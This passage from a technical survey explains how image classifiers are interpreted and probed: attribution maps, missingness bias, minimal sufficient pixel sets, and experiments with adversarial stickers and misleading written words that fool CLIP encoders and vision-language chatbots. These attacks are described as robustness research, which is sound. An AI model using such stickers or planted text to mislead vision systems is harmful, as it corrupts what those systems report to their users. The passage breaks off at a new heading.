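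Measuring pairs of patches as well as single ones would distinguish these rules, but a ViT with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, and pairwise measurements would still miss interactions among three or more patches. Some methods instead look for a set of patches that work together. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) builds on one that adds regions greedily to restore the class score, and also searches for regions whose removal pushes the label towards a competing class. Even a complete table of u(S) would describe only the network's behaviour, not how the network computes it, because a network can compute "either cue" by taking the larger of two signals or by adding them and capping the total.

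None of these scores can capture the absence of a cue. A network might classify a skin lesion as malignant partly because the photograph lacks a coloured patch that is common in benign cases, but the malignant image then contains no such patch to cover. *What is Missing?* (2026) therefore also uses non-target attributions, which compute the map for one class on an image from another class. In a benign image that contains the coloured patch, the map for "malignant" can show the patch counting against that class.

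### Gradients and relevance propagation

Removal methods may need hundreds or thousands of runs, whereas a gradient needs only one run forward and one backward. The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes as the pixel's value changes slightly. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) explains the resulting map as a linear approximation of the network around the image x_0:

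z_c(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient of z_c at x_0

The map shows the sizes of the entries of w, which measure how sensitive the logit is to a tiny change in a pixel's colour. Removing the pixel may have a very different effect. If the logit has levelled off because there is already plenty of evidence, the gradient can be near zero on the patches that supply that evidence.

The two-patch example shows this if each cue has a strength, *a* or *b*, between 0 and 1. One smooth version of the either-or rule is z = 4(a + b − ab), the "both" rule is z = 4ab, and the additive rule is z = 2a + 2b. Their derivatives with respect to *a* are 4(1 − b), 4b and 2. On the full image, where *a* and *b* are both 1, these equal 0, 4 and 2, the same as the occlusion scores.

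Integrated gradients deal with the levelling-off by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x′, often a black one, to the real image:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · (average of ∂z_c/∂x_i over the path from x′ to x)

The scores add up to z_c(x) − z_c(x′). In the example, both strengths rise together from 0 to 1, and the average derivative is 2 under all three rules. Integrated gradients thus give credit to the either-or cues, which the plain gradient does not, but like Shapley values they do not distinguish between the rules.

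With a black baseline, a black pixel has x_i − x′_i = 0 and scores zero however much the network depends on it, so a black watermark would not appear in the map. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) cites earlier work in which the maps changed significantly with the baseline colour.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the heatmaps in Lapuschkin and colleagues' Clever Hans study, starts with the logit and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit *j* divides its relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

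R_i = Σ_j [ a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj ] · R_j

Here a_i is the value of unit *i* and w_ij the weight of its connection to unit *j*. If a unit with relevance 6 received 2 from one input and 1 from another, it passes 4 to the first and 2 to the second. The total relevance stays the same down to the pixels, apart from the effects of constants in the layers and small terms that prevent division by zero.

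A relevance score is thus a share of the logit assigned by a rule, not a measured effect of changing the image. Practitioners use several variants of the rule, some of which treat positive and negative contributions separately, and these variants can give different maps. Because the rule depends on the network's internal structure, even two networks that compute the same function can receive different maps.

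### Why a Grad-CAM cell is not a patch

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. If B_v is the feature map of channel *v*, the method computes

α_v = average over all positions of ∂z_c/∂B_v

map = max(0, Σ_v α_v B_v)

The weight α_v estimates how strongly the class logit responds to channel *v*, and a cell is bright when channels with large positive weights are active there. For a ResNet-50, the result is a 7 × 7 grid, which software enlarges and smooths to cover the photograph. Each cell then covers 32 × 32 pixels.

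Other pixels can also affect the cell, because its receptive field is much wider. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) measured how far this influence reaches in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained a network resembling VGG-16 whose last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 cells, and permanently cut the connections from the lower nine rows of cells to the classifier. These nine rows lie over the bottom 144 of the image's 224 pixel rows, but only the lowest 54 pixel rows lost all influence on the output. The other 90 still affected it through cells higher up.

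In the same experiment, Grad-CAM also highlighted parts of the bottom strip, although nothing there could affect the logit. Grad-CAM uses one weight per channel for the whole image, so a channel that matters in the upper half also adds to the heatmap wherever it is active in the lower half. HiResCAM, a variant that gives each position its own weight, left the strip dark. But it blanked everything above the strip that lay beneath the disconnected cells as well. In total it blanked 61% of the image, although only 24% could not affect the logit.

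At the last layer of a standard ResNet, Grad-CAM loses no information by using a single weight per channel. The final averaging step makes each channel's gradient the same at every position, so Grad-CAM's sum is proportional to the cell scores that Karjauv read out.

### Attention maps in vision transformers

A ViT computes attention weights on its way to an answer, and it is tempting to display them. In one attention head, the weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

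α_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d)

where q_i and k_j are vectors that the head computes from the two tokens and *d* is their length. The weights over all tokens add up to 1. The simplest attention map shows the weights that the class token gives to the patch tokens in the last layer, averaged over the heads.

A weight of 0.3 means that 30% of the mixture the head computes comes from that token. The weight doesn't show whether the token's content raises the logit for "tench", lowers it or has no effect. By the last layer, the token also holds information from other patches. Izadi and colleagues found that patch tokens draw increasingly on other patches of the same object in the early layers, and that this bias weakens after the middle of the network as more of the background mixes in.

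Attention rollout tries to follow the mixing back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer *l* to get a matrix A_l, adds the identity matrix I because each token also keeps its own content, and multiplies the layers together:

R = ½(A_L + I) · … · ½(A_2 + I) · ½(A_1 + I)

Attention rollout uses the class token's row of R as its map. It accounts for the routes between tokens but leaves out the small networks between attention steps. Its formula also doesn't include the class, so for a given image the maps for "tench" and "goldfish" are identical. Other methods make the map depend on the class by combining attention with gradients. Izadi and colleagues found that rollout did worse than Grad-CAM on all four ViTs they tested. Their own method copies a patch's internal values into a run on a blank image.

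### What to put in place of a missing patch

Computing u(S) requires showing the network an image with parts missing, but a convolutional network needs a value for every pixel. Common fills for the missing parts are black, grey, the average colour and a blurred copy of the image, but the network may respond to the fill itself. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may classify an oval region on a plain canvas as a balloon. Similarly, Karjauv's spider's web was classified as a "garden spider" when it was covered.

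Covert and colleagues argue for averaging the network's output over everything that could plausibly fill the gap, given the visible patches:

u(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Averaging the logit over plausible completions of the hidden patches is the only choice consistent with both the laws of probability and the real distribution of images, but it has a drawback for studying shortcuts. Suppose a network identifies garbage trucks by looking only at the hopper. If only the logo is visible, most plausible completions are garbage trucks with hoppers, so revealing the logo raises the average garbage-truck logit, and the logo gets credit even though the network ignores it. The score therefore combines the network's reliance on a patch with the information that patch carries about the rest of the image.

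A generative model can supply one such completion. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) modifies LIME to fill removed superpixels with generated content instead of grey. The result depends on the generative model as well as the classifier.

To study how simple fills affect a network, Jain and colleagues removed squares of 16 × 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet validation images, painting them black for a ResNet-50. With half of each image gone, the network's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which resemble the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant squares first, and once a quarter of the image was missing, most of the new labels had little to do with the original one. They call this effect missingness bias.

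Average and random colours produced much the same bias. Blurring reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Blurring also doesn't fully remove a patch, since people could still roughly recognise completely blurred images.

The fill can also determine whether a region seems sufficient. In one example from *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), a ViT was shown a selected region of a spaniel photograph. It gave the correct class a probability of 0.34 when the rest of the image was grey and 0.93 when the rest was a blurred version of the original. The comparison favours blur because the method had selected the region using blurred surroundings.

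These effects also appear in attribution maps. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet, using eight different colours to fill in removed patches, and compared the top-scoring patches. The maps for different colours agreed barely more than random ones. Removing the patches that LIME ranked highest changed the ResNet's labels about as fast as removing random patches, so the test couldn't measure the quality of the ranking. Training the ResNet on images with half their patches blacked out largely fixed this, but the resulting map describes the retrained network, not the original.

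An experimenter can also remove patches from a ViT by deleting their tokens after the network has added their positions, so that attention uses only the remaining tokens. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small ViT, the predicted labels stayed spread across the classes, and when a label changed, the new one was usually related to the old one. Painting patches black also disturbed the ViT less than the ResNet, but deleting tokens worked better. LIME maps made by deletion can't vary with the fill colour because there is no fill, but this consistency doesn't by itself make them faithful.

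*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends ViTs for debugging, arguing that deleting tokens causes no missingness bias. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a ViT trained only on complete images may still react to a shorter list of tokens.

A patch also has to be deleted early, before its information spreads to other patches. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) computes Shapley values for Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about pictures, and compares six ways of making a token absent. The preferred method stops the language model from attending to the token. But the visual tokens come from a separate image encoder, where patches have normally already exchanged information, so traces of an excluded patch can remain in other tokens.

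With black patches, ViTs can fail badly too. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a ViT that correctly detected a brain tumour but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often each class comes up:

bias = D_KL( class frequencies on masked images ‖ class frequencies on complete images )

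D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. If a network classifies half of the complete scans as healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37. Part of such a shift could be reasonable, because masks sometimes hide the tumour, but the skew persisted when the researchers left unmasked the central patches where tumours were most likely. The measure can also miss errors, because wrong changes in opposite directions cancel out.

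The remedy leaves the network unchanged and corrects its logits with a linear formula, Wz + b, fitted so that the label on a masked image matches the label on the complete one. With this correction, LIME and SHAP (a family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP) found patches that, when shown alone, better preserved the network's confidence. The resulting attribution maps describe the network and its correction together. Because the correction is fitted to restore the original label, it may also hide some of the real effect of losing a patch.

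## Searches for the smallest part of an image that keeps the label

An attribution map ranks an image's patches but doesn't show how few the classifier needs. Other methods hide as much of the image as possible without changing the classifier's label. Carter, Jain and colleagues used such a search in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021) to show that networks can classify small photographs from 5% of their pixels, even when people see only scattered dots.

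Let f_c(x) be the probability that a network gives class *c* for image x, and let x_S be the image with only the pixels in the set S visible. Carter and colleagues replace the hidden pixels with the average colour of the dataset. S is a minimal sufficient subset at a threshold τ, such as 0.99, if

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ, and f_c(x_T) < τ for every smaller set T inside S

Fifty pixels have about 10¹⁵ subsets, so no program can check the second condition directly. In practice, programs look for a 1-minimal set, meaning only that removing any single pixel takes the probability below τ. Such a set can still contain a much smaller sufficient one. For example, in a set of three pixels, the probability might be below τ for every pair but at least τ for one pixel alone.

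### Backward selection

Carter and colleagues' search starts with the whole image and hides one pixel at a time until nothing is visible. At each step, it tests every visible pixel and hides the one whose removal lowers the probability least. It then restores the pixels in reverse order until the probability reaches τ. The result is 1-minimal, meaning that hiding any one of its pixels would bring the probability below τ. The probability was below τ just before the last pixel was restored, and hiding any other pixel instead would lower it at least as much, since the search originally chose which pixel to hide from this same set.

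Searching an image with *p* pixels takes about *p*²/2 runs of the network, or about 525,000 for a CIFAR-10 image and 4 billion for an ImageNet image of 299 × 299 pixels. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore introduced Batched Gradient SIS (sufficient input subset). It uses the gradient of the probability with respect to the mask to estimate the effect of hiding each pixel, and hides 100 pixels at a time, so about 900 gradient calculations are enough. The method checks that the final subset reaches the threshold, but the subset may include pixels that aren't needed to reach it.

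### Classifying images from 5% of their pixels

On CIFAR-10, subsets that kept 99% confidence contained on average only 22 to 26 of the 1,024 pixels, depending on the network. Carter and colleagues then kept the last 5% of pixels (51) in every image, set the rest to zero and measured accuracy. They also trained new networks on nothing but these pixels, and repeated both tests with 5% of pixels chosen at random:

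| Network | Original network, whole images | Original network, selected 5% | New network trained on selected 5% | Original network, random 5% | New network trained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 10.1% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 10.0% | 53.7% |

The original networks were as accurate on the selected pixels as on whole images, and on average slightly more confident. Four people tried to classify 100 of these images. They got 19.2% right with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. Guessing would give 10%, and people score about 94% on whole CIFAR-10 images. Carter and colleagues call the networks' behaviour overinterpretation, which means finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to people.

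On ImageNet, the accuracy of Inception v3, a convolutional network, fell from 77.2% on whole images to 73.9% on the selected 10% of pixels. A new network trained on those pixels reached 71.4%. ResNet-50's accuracy fell much further, from 76.1% to 45.1%, though a new ResNet-50 trained on the pixels selected for the first one reached 65.7%.

Many of Inception's subsets lay outside the object. The pixels kept for a pizza traced the plate and the table, those for a giant panda included bamboo, and those for a traffic light showed sky. Across 1,000 images, the subsets clustered near the borders, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. The search method may be partly responsible, because the batched search also tended to select pixels near the borders on CIFAR-10. Carter and colleagues attribute the difference from the slower search to the many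 equally valid subsets in each image.

### Pixel positions can reveal the label

A masked image contains information in both the colours and the positions of its visible pixels. Backward selection chooses the positions using a trained network that has already classified the whole image, so the positions themselves may indicate the class. A choice of 51 pixels out of 1,024 can carry up to 288 bits, far more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten classes.

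In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train two networks together. A selector receives the whole image and picks some pixels, and a predictor receives only those pixels. On MNIST's handwritten digits, one such method picked a single pixel per image, and its predictor still labelled 96.0% of the digits correctly. One pixel shows almost nothing of a digit, but its position can indicate the label if the selector picks from one area for a 3 and another for an 8. A network trained on randomly masked digits, which could not have learned this code, labelled only 11.4% correctly from the same pixels.

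In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) separate the two kinds of information with an equation. If C is the class, M the mask, x′ the masked image and I the mutual information (how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another), then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The first term on the right is the information about the label that the visible colours add once the mask is known, and the second is the information in the mask alone. The third term can cancel the second only if the mask is hard to recover from the masked image. When every hidden pixel has the same colour, a network can easily recover the mask, so the third term is close to zero and the label leaks through the mask.

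To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks of CIFAR-10 images, without the images' colours. With masks from one attribution method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for whole images. Their remedy, ROAD, fills each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask harder to detect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a ROAD test because of this leakage.

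Like Jethani's predictor, Carter and colleagues' new networks can learn what the positions of the selected pixels mean. One of the paper's results suggests that they did. A ResNet20 trained on pixels that a ResNet18 had selected reached 94.9%, compared with 92.5% when trained on whole images. Fifty-one pixels can't contain more information about the class than the image they come from, but their positions can pass on the decisions of the more accurate ResNet18. Rong and colleagues tested masks from other methods, so how much Carter and colleagues' masks leak is unknown. Training a network on those masks alone would measure it.

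This objection doesn't apply to the original networks, which had trained only on whole images and so couldn't have learned a code. They still gave the same labels when shown 5% of the pixels. The objection doesn't affect the test with people either, though that test was small and its participants had no practice with masked pictures.

The reason the original networks respond to these pixels is less clear. Carter and colleagues argue that the pixels carry real statistical patterns of the dataset. But there are about 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 51 pixels, and the search looks for one that a particular network classifies with high confidence, so it might only find dot patterns that happen to trigger that network. The subsets also transferred poorly to other networks. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start,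 reached only 25.8% on them. VGG16 reached 27.5% and ResNet20 29.2%. Carter and colleagues conclude that the data contain many different patterns a network could learn, but quirks of the individual network would explain the poor transfer equally well.

The random subsets are better evidence that the benchmarks contain such signals, because their positions can't depend on the class. Networks trained on a random 5% of CIFAR-10 pixels were right about half the time. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on a random 10% of pixels reached 64.5% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for selected pixels, and its top-5 accuracy was slightly higher (85.4% against 83.7%). A random tenth of the pixels is therefore enough to recover most ImageNet labels. This doesn't show that the signals are incidental, though, because those pixels still give a coarse view of the whole scene, including the object.

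### From scattered pixels to patches

Evidence about local cues has to come from searches over patches, because fifty-one scattered pixels can span the whole image. A search over patches also has far fewer combinations to exploit than a search over pixels, and each patch shows a recognisable piece of the scene.

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) uses beam search over coarse patches, which extends several promising combinations at once and so can find more than one sufficient set. For 80% of ImageNet images, the search found a sufficient set covering at most a fifth of the image. The average image had two sets with no patch in common, or five if any two sets could share one patch.

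Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, used this search to compare architectures. They divided each of 5,000 ImageNet images into 7 × 7 patches and blurred the hidden ones. A set S counted as sufficient if it kept at least 90% of the probability that the class had on the whole image:

f_c(x_S) ≥ 0.9 · f_c(x)

They then removed patches from each minimal set one at a time and counted the smaller subsets that still kept at least half of the original probability. A high count means that confidence declines gradually as patches disappear, and Jiang and colleagues call such a network compositional. A disjunctive network loses confidence quickly when part of a set disappears, but has several other small sets to fall back on. The last column below repeats the count with hidden patches set to zero (grey):

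| Network | Minimal sets per image | Patches per set | Smaller subsets, blurred | Smaller subsets, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 | 234 |
| LeViT-256 | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 | 235 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 | 769 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 | 1,374 |

LeViT-256, a transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network, is the clearest disjunctive case, while Swin-T, an ordinary transformer, is compositional. The division doesn't follow architecture neatly, since ConvNeXt-T is convolutional but compositional, and ResNet50 has fewer alternative sets than Swin-T. The differences in set size are modest, and the choice of fill can reverse them. With grey patches, Swin-T needed 7.0 patches per set and ResNet50 needed 7.7.

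The counts of smaller subsets differ far more, but larger sets have more subsets. A set of 12 patches has 4,096 subsets and a set of 6 has only 64, so a few images with large sets can dominate the average. Jiang and colleagues largely avoid this problem in one experiment, which compares two versions of a ConvNeXt trained with different normalisation. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, rescales all channels of an image together, while batch normalisation, common in older convolutional networks, rescales each channel separately across many images. Both versions had 9.3 minimal sets per image and about 6.5 patches per set, but switching to batch normalisation cut the number of smaller subsets from 3,090 to 673. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong channels dominate the decision.

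They also tested whether the parts that matter to one network matter to another. They made a heatmap with one network, revealed the image to a second network in the heatmap's order, and scored the second network's average confidence on a scale from 0 (a fully blurred image) to 1 (the original). Most scores for pairs of different networks were between 0.7 and 0.9. This measure differs from Carter and colleagues' accuracy, but the scores suggest that coarse regions transfer between networks much better than scattered pixels do.

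### What should count as sufficient?

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object to the threshold that Jiang and colleagues used because it depends on the network's confidence in the whole image, which may be low. For example, a network might label a photograph "grey fox" with a probability of only 0.30. A set of patches that gives "grey fox" 0.28 and "hyena" 0.50 would pass the 90% test, although the network would label those patches "hyena".

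The objection does not apply to the minimal sets when the prediction is confident. If the original probability is at least 0.56, then 90% of it is more than one half, so no other class can score higher. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) reports that sets found at the 90% threshold usually but not always keep the top class. The objection matters more for Jiang and colleagues' counts of smaller subsets. The threshold for those subsets is half of the original probability, which can never exceed one half, so the classifier may give some of them a different label.

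Kelly and colleagues instead call a set of pixels sufficient if it restores the original top class. Their program, ReX, hides combinations of large regions, divides the regions that matter into smaller ones, and repeats this from different starting divisions to rank the pixels by their influence. It then reveals pixels in that order until the classifier gives the original label again. This definition has the opposite weakness, because with 1,000 classes a label can come first with a very low probability. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's confidence is very low for some of their sets.

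Kelly and colleagues compared 15 ImageNet networks. The average pixel set covered about 5% of the image for the largest ConvNeXt and EVA models (EVA models are very large vision transformers) and about 25% for Inception-ResNet V2. Sets from different architectures overlapped little, with average scores between 0.14 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 means identical. They suggest that the small sets may be a sign of overfitting. Small sets could also mean that these networks tolerate blank surroundings better, since ReX hides pixels by setting them to zero.

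The choice of definition may affect whether misclassified images have smaller or larger sets than correctly classified ones. In Carter and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets. In Kelly and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the sets for misclassified images were larger by about 2.6% of the image area. The two studies also used different data and networks, so the cause of the discrepancy is uncertain.

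A fixed threshold such as 0.99 also makes the size of a subset depend on the scale of a network's confidence scores. Carter and colleagues divided all of their ResNet18's logits by a constant, which made its probabilities more realistic without changing any label. The average subset grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image.

### Minimal sets inside the network

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) searches for minimal sufficient sets among a network's internal values. The units it searches over are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer in a convolutional network, or the patch tokens entering the last block in a ViT. Setting a unit to zero avoids having to choose a fill colour for the image, but later layers may still respond unusually to the zeros.

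The search uses delta debugging, a technique programmers use to find which part of an input makes software fail. It splits the units in half and sets one half to zero. If the label stays the same, it discards that half and starts again with the rest. If removing either half changes the label, it divides the units into smaller groups. In one of Khadka and colleagues' examples, the label depends on units 2 and 4 out of eight. The search discards units 5 to 8 together, then unit 1, then unit 3, and stops because removing either remaining unit changes the label.

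For networks whose last step adds up separate contributions, such as ResNet-50, Khadka and colleagues use a faster search that tests each unit only once. They state that this also guarantees 1-minimality, but it can fail when some units favour a competing class. Suppose four units contribute 3, −4, 8 and −5 to the lead of the correct class over its only rival. The search keeps the first unit, because the other three sum to −1. It then discards the second, keeps the third and discards the fourth. The final set contains the units worth 3 and 8, which is not 1-minimal because the unit worth 8 would preserve the label by itself.

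DD-CAM turns the selected units into a heatmap. On 1,000 chest X-rays, its maps overlapped with radiologists' boxes more than those of seven related methods did, with an average score of 0.263 (1 is a perfect match) against 0.181 for the next best. This score measures agreement with radiologists, not faithfulness to the network. A minimal set of units is also not a minimal set of image patches, because feature maps and late patch tokens both draw on many patches.

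### Many answers for one image

Delta debugging and a single run of backward selection each return one minimal set, even when several exist. On photographs of a water tower and a school bus, Jiang and colleagues found 50 minimal sets for a transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network, and between 3 and 19 for the other models. Which set a program reports depends on its starting point, search order and tie-breaking rule. Carter and colleagues traced a cluster of pixels along the bottom edge of ResNet20's subsets to the tie-breaking rule. When they broke ties at random, the pixels moved towards the centre.

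If revealing more of an image never makes a network lose the label, two sufficient sets with no patch in common are both unnecessary, like the logo and the hopper in the either-or classifier. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves more generally that every sufficient set in such a network shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. If revealing more can lose the label, this is no longer guaranteed, and a sufficient set can lie entirely outside the region whose removal would change the answer. Real networks don't always gain confidence as more of the image becomes visible. Carter and colleagues' networks were on average more confident with 95% of the image hidden.

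Even a perfect search could therefore find a cue that has no effect on the network's label in ordinary photographs. For example, a classifier might base its label on the body of the vehicle whenever any of it is visible, and on the logo only when none of it is. If everything in a photograph of a garbage truck is masked except the logo, this classifier keeps the label, so the logo is a minimal sufficient set. But when the body is visible, painting out the logo doesn't change the label, and neither does pasting the logo onto a minivan.

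The bamboo in the panda's subset may therefore be a shortcut. To find out whether Inception relies on the bamboo, an experimenter has to change it while keeping the panda in view.

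## Experiments that add, swap or suppress a cue

An experimenter can add a cue that points to a wrong class, give an object the cue of another class, or weaken a cue that is already in the picture, such as the panda's bamboo. These changes can give different answers for the same network, as they do for the either-or classifier from the first section. (Researchers also plant cues to grade attribution maps, which is a separate use of the technique.)

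### A sticker that sets the label

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG-16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in full view.

A computer had generated the sticker's pattern to trigger this class, without tailoring it to the scene. Brown and colleagues pasted such patches at random positions into randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and fooled several networks. Patches disguised as a tie-dye peace sign kept much of their effect. A large enough region can therefore determine the label almost regardless of what else the image shows.

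For comparison, the researchers pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster, which worked far less well. They suggest that the sticker works because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, even if it shows several things. A network therefore has to learn which item is the most salient, and the sticker is more salient than any real object. They predicted, but didn't test, that a program that labels each object separately would label the sticker a toaster without changing its labels for the rest of the scene.

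The weak result for the real toaster also shows why a cue made to fool a network reveals little about how it classifies ordinary photographs, which contain toasters but not these stickers. The sticker came from a search through an enormous number of possible patterns for one that would dominate the output. Its success proves that such a pattern exists, but not that anything like it occurs in ordinary photographs or influences their labels. Carter and colleagues' selected pixels have the same weakness. A cue that people find in real photographs, such as writing, is a better guide to how a network classifies them.

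### Written words that override the object

CLIP can classify images without training on the classes. It converts the image and each candidate label into vectors and picks the label whose vector is closest in direction to the image's. The internet pictures in its training data often contain writing, so it also learned to recognize written words.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to words about it. One unit that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign. The researchers wrote words over 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the top label changed to a target class:

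| Text on the image | Target class | Pixels changed | Images relabelled as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Adding the word "pizza" to one photograph of a chihuahua lowered CLIP's probability for "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5% and raised "pizza" to 83.7%. The words "trash" and "meow" also affected CLIP's output, although neither is the name of an ImageNet class, so CLIP can't simply have matched the letters to a label, and the meaning of the word has an effect.

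These rates are not typical of words in general, because Goh and colleagues looked for words that worked. Each picture also had eight copies of the word spread across it, so the experiment is a poor test of a single region. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* also reports that photographs of handwritten text can often fool CLIP, but gives no rate.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) provide a better test. They took 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word written on it, such as "taxi" next to a clock. They made a second version of each photograph by covering the word with the note's colour, and a third by typing the word back in. The object, the note and the background stay the same, so any difference in the label comes from the writing. The network chooses between only two labels, the object and the written word, so random guessing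 would be correct 50% of the time.

Across 99 image-text encoders, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and the typed word lowered it by 36. The drop varied greatly between encoders. For one of OpenAI's original CLIP models, a large ViT, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, so the model predicted the word instead of the object in about two photographs out of three. For a SigLIP model, it fell only from 99.2% to 81.4%. Accuracy was lower when the note took up more of the picture.

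Training data made a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViTs of the same design trained on differently filtered versions of the same pool of web images. Accuracy with the handwritten word was 91.8% when the filter selected images whose texts overlapped with ImageNet's class names, and 71.2% when it selected images that an OpenAI CLIP model had matched closely with their texts. The second filter probably favours pictures with their own captions written on them, which would teach the new network to rely on writing as the CLIP model did.

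Many chatbots that accept images pass the output of a CLIP-style encoder to a language model. The LLaVA models in the SCAM test all use the OpenAI encoder that scored 33.9%. On the images with handwritten words, LLaVA scored 58.0% with a language model of 13 billion weights and 84.9% with one of 34 billion. The larger model evidently used information about the object that the encoder's similarity scores did not reflect. The most robust models in the test were GPT-4o, which lost only 2.7 points, and Claude Sonnet 4, which lost 8.2. Newer models have since replaced both.

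The encoders are still vulnerable to misleading text. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, tested five CLIP ViTs of different sizes. Their average accuracy was between 45.6% and 57.7% on four sets of images with misleading text, compared with 81.5% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. When the researchers suppressed the attention heads that respond to writing, accuracy on the misleading images rose to between 69.9% and 82.4%. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports substantial gains from a similar change to the encoders of several large vision-language models, so misleading text was still causing errors in those models.

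Even so, a test that sets a word against an object exaggerates how much words matter in everyday use. A photograph of a clock beside a note that reads "taxi" contains both the clock and the word, but the two-way choice offers no label that covers both. In ordinary photographs, writing usually agrees with the object, as it does on the roof of a taxi. To measure how much CLIP relies on writing in such photographs, an experimenter would have to erase the helpful words and count how many images CLIP no longer labels correctly. Covering the notes in SCAM doesn't measure this, because the words on them are always misleading.

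### Noise on the object or behind it

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues damaged existing cues instead of adding new ones. They collected about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, with an outline of the object in each. They added random noise either to the object or to everything around it, and compared how much accuracy fell in each case.

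Let a_obj be a network's accuracy with noise on the object, a_back its accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the two. Their measure is

relative foreground sensitivity = (a_back − a_obj) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

The sensitivity runs from −1, when only noise on the background matters, to 1, when only noise on the object does. The denominator is the largest possible gap between the two accuracies, given their average. If accuracy is 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object, the average is 80%, the largest possible gap is 40 points, and the sensitivity is 20/40 = 0.5. Without this correction, networks that tolerate noise well would seem insensitive to the object.

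On average, the networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background, but for photographs of ships the reverse was often true. ResNets trained adversarially, on images with small changes designed to fool the network, had the lowest relative sensitivity to the object. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to greater vulnerability to such changes. Contrastive training, in which a network learns to match related images or texts, also lowered relative sensitivity to the object. In transformers, this sensitivity rose as the noise got stronger, while in ResNets it stayed about the same.

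Noise destroys evidence in the region it covers, but it may also disturb how a network processes other regions. A further experiment by Moayeri and colleagues suggests that this disturbance matters in ResNets. They replaced the backgrounds with plain grey and trained a new final layer on the resulting images. The transformers recovered high accuracy, but the ResNets did not. The object was untouched, so if the ResNets' features had still described it as well as before, the new layer should have been able to use them. Background evidence therefore does not fully explain a ResNet's sensitivity to the background.

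The researchers also compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with the outlines of the objects. The average overlap was similar for all network types, although the networks had differed greatly in the noise tests. The heatmaps were more useful for finding individual cases. When the researchers sorted images by how little the heatmap favoured the object, they found ships with highlighted water and birds with highlighted twigs.

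### Texture against shape

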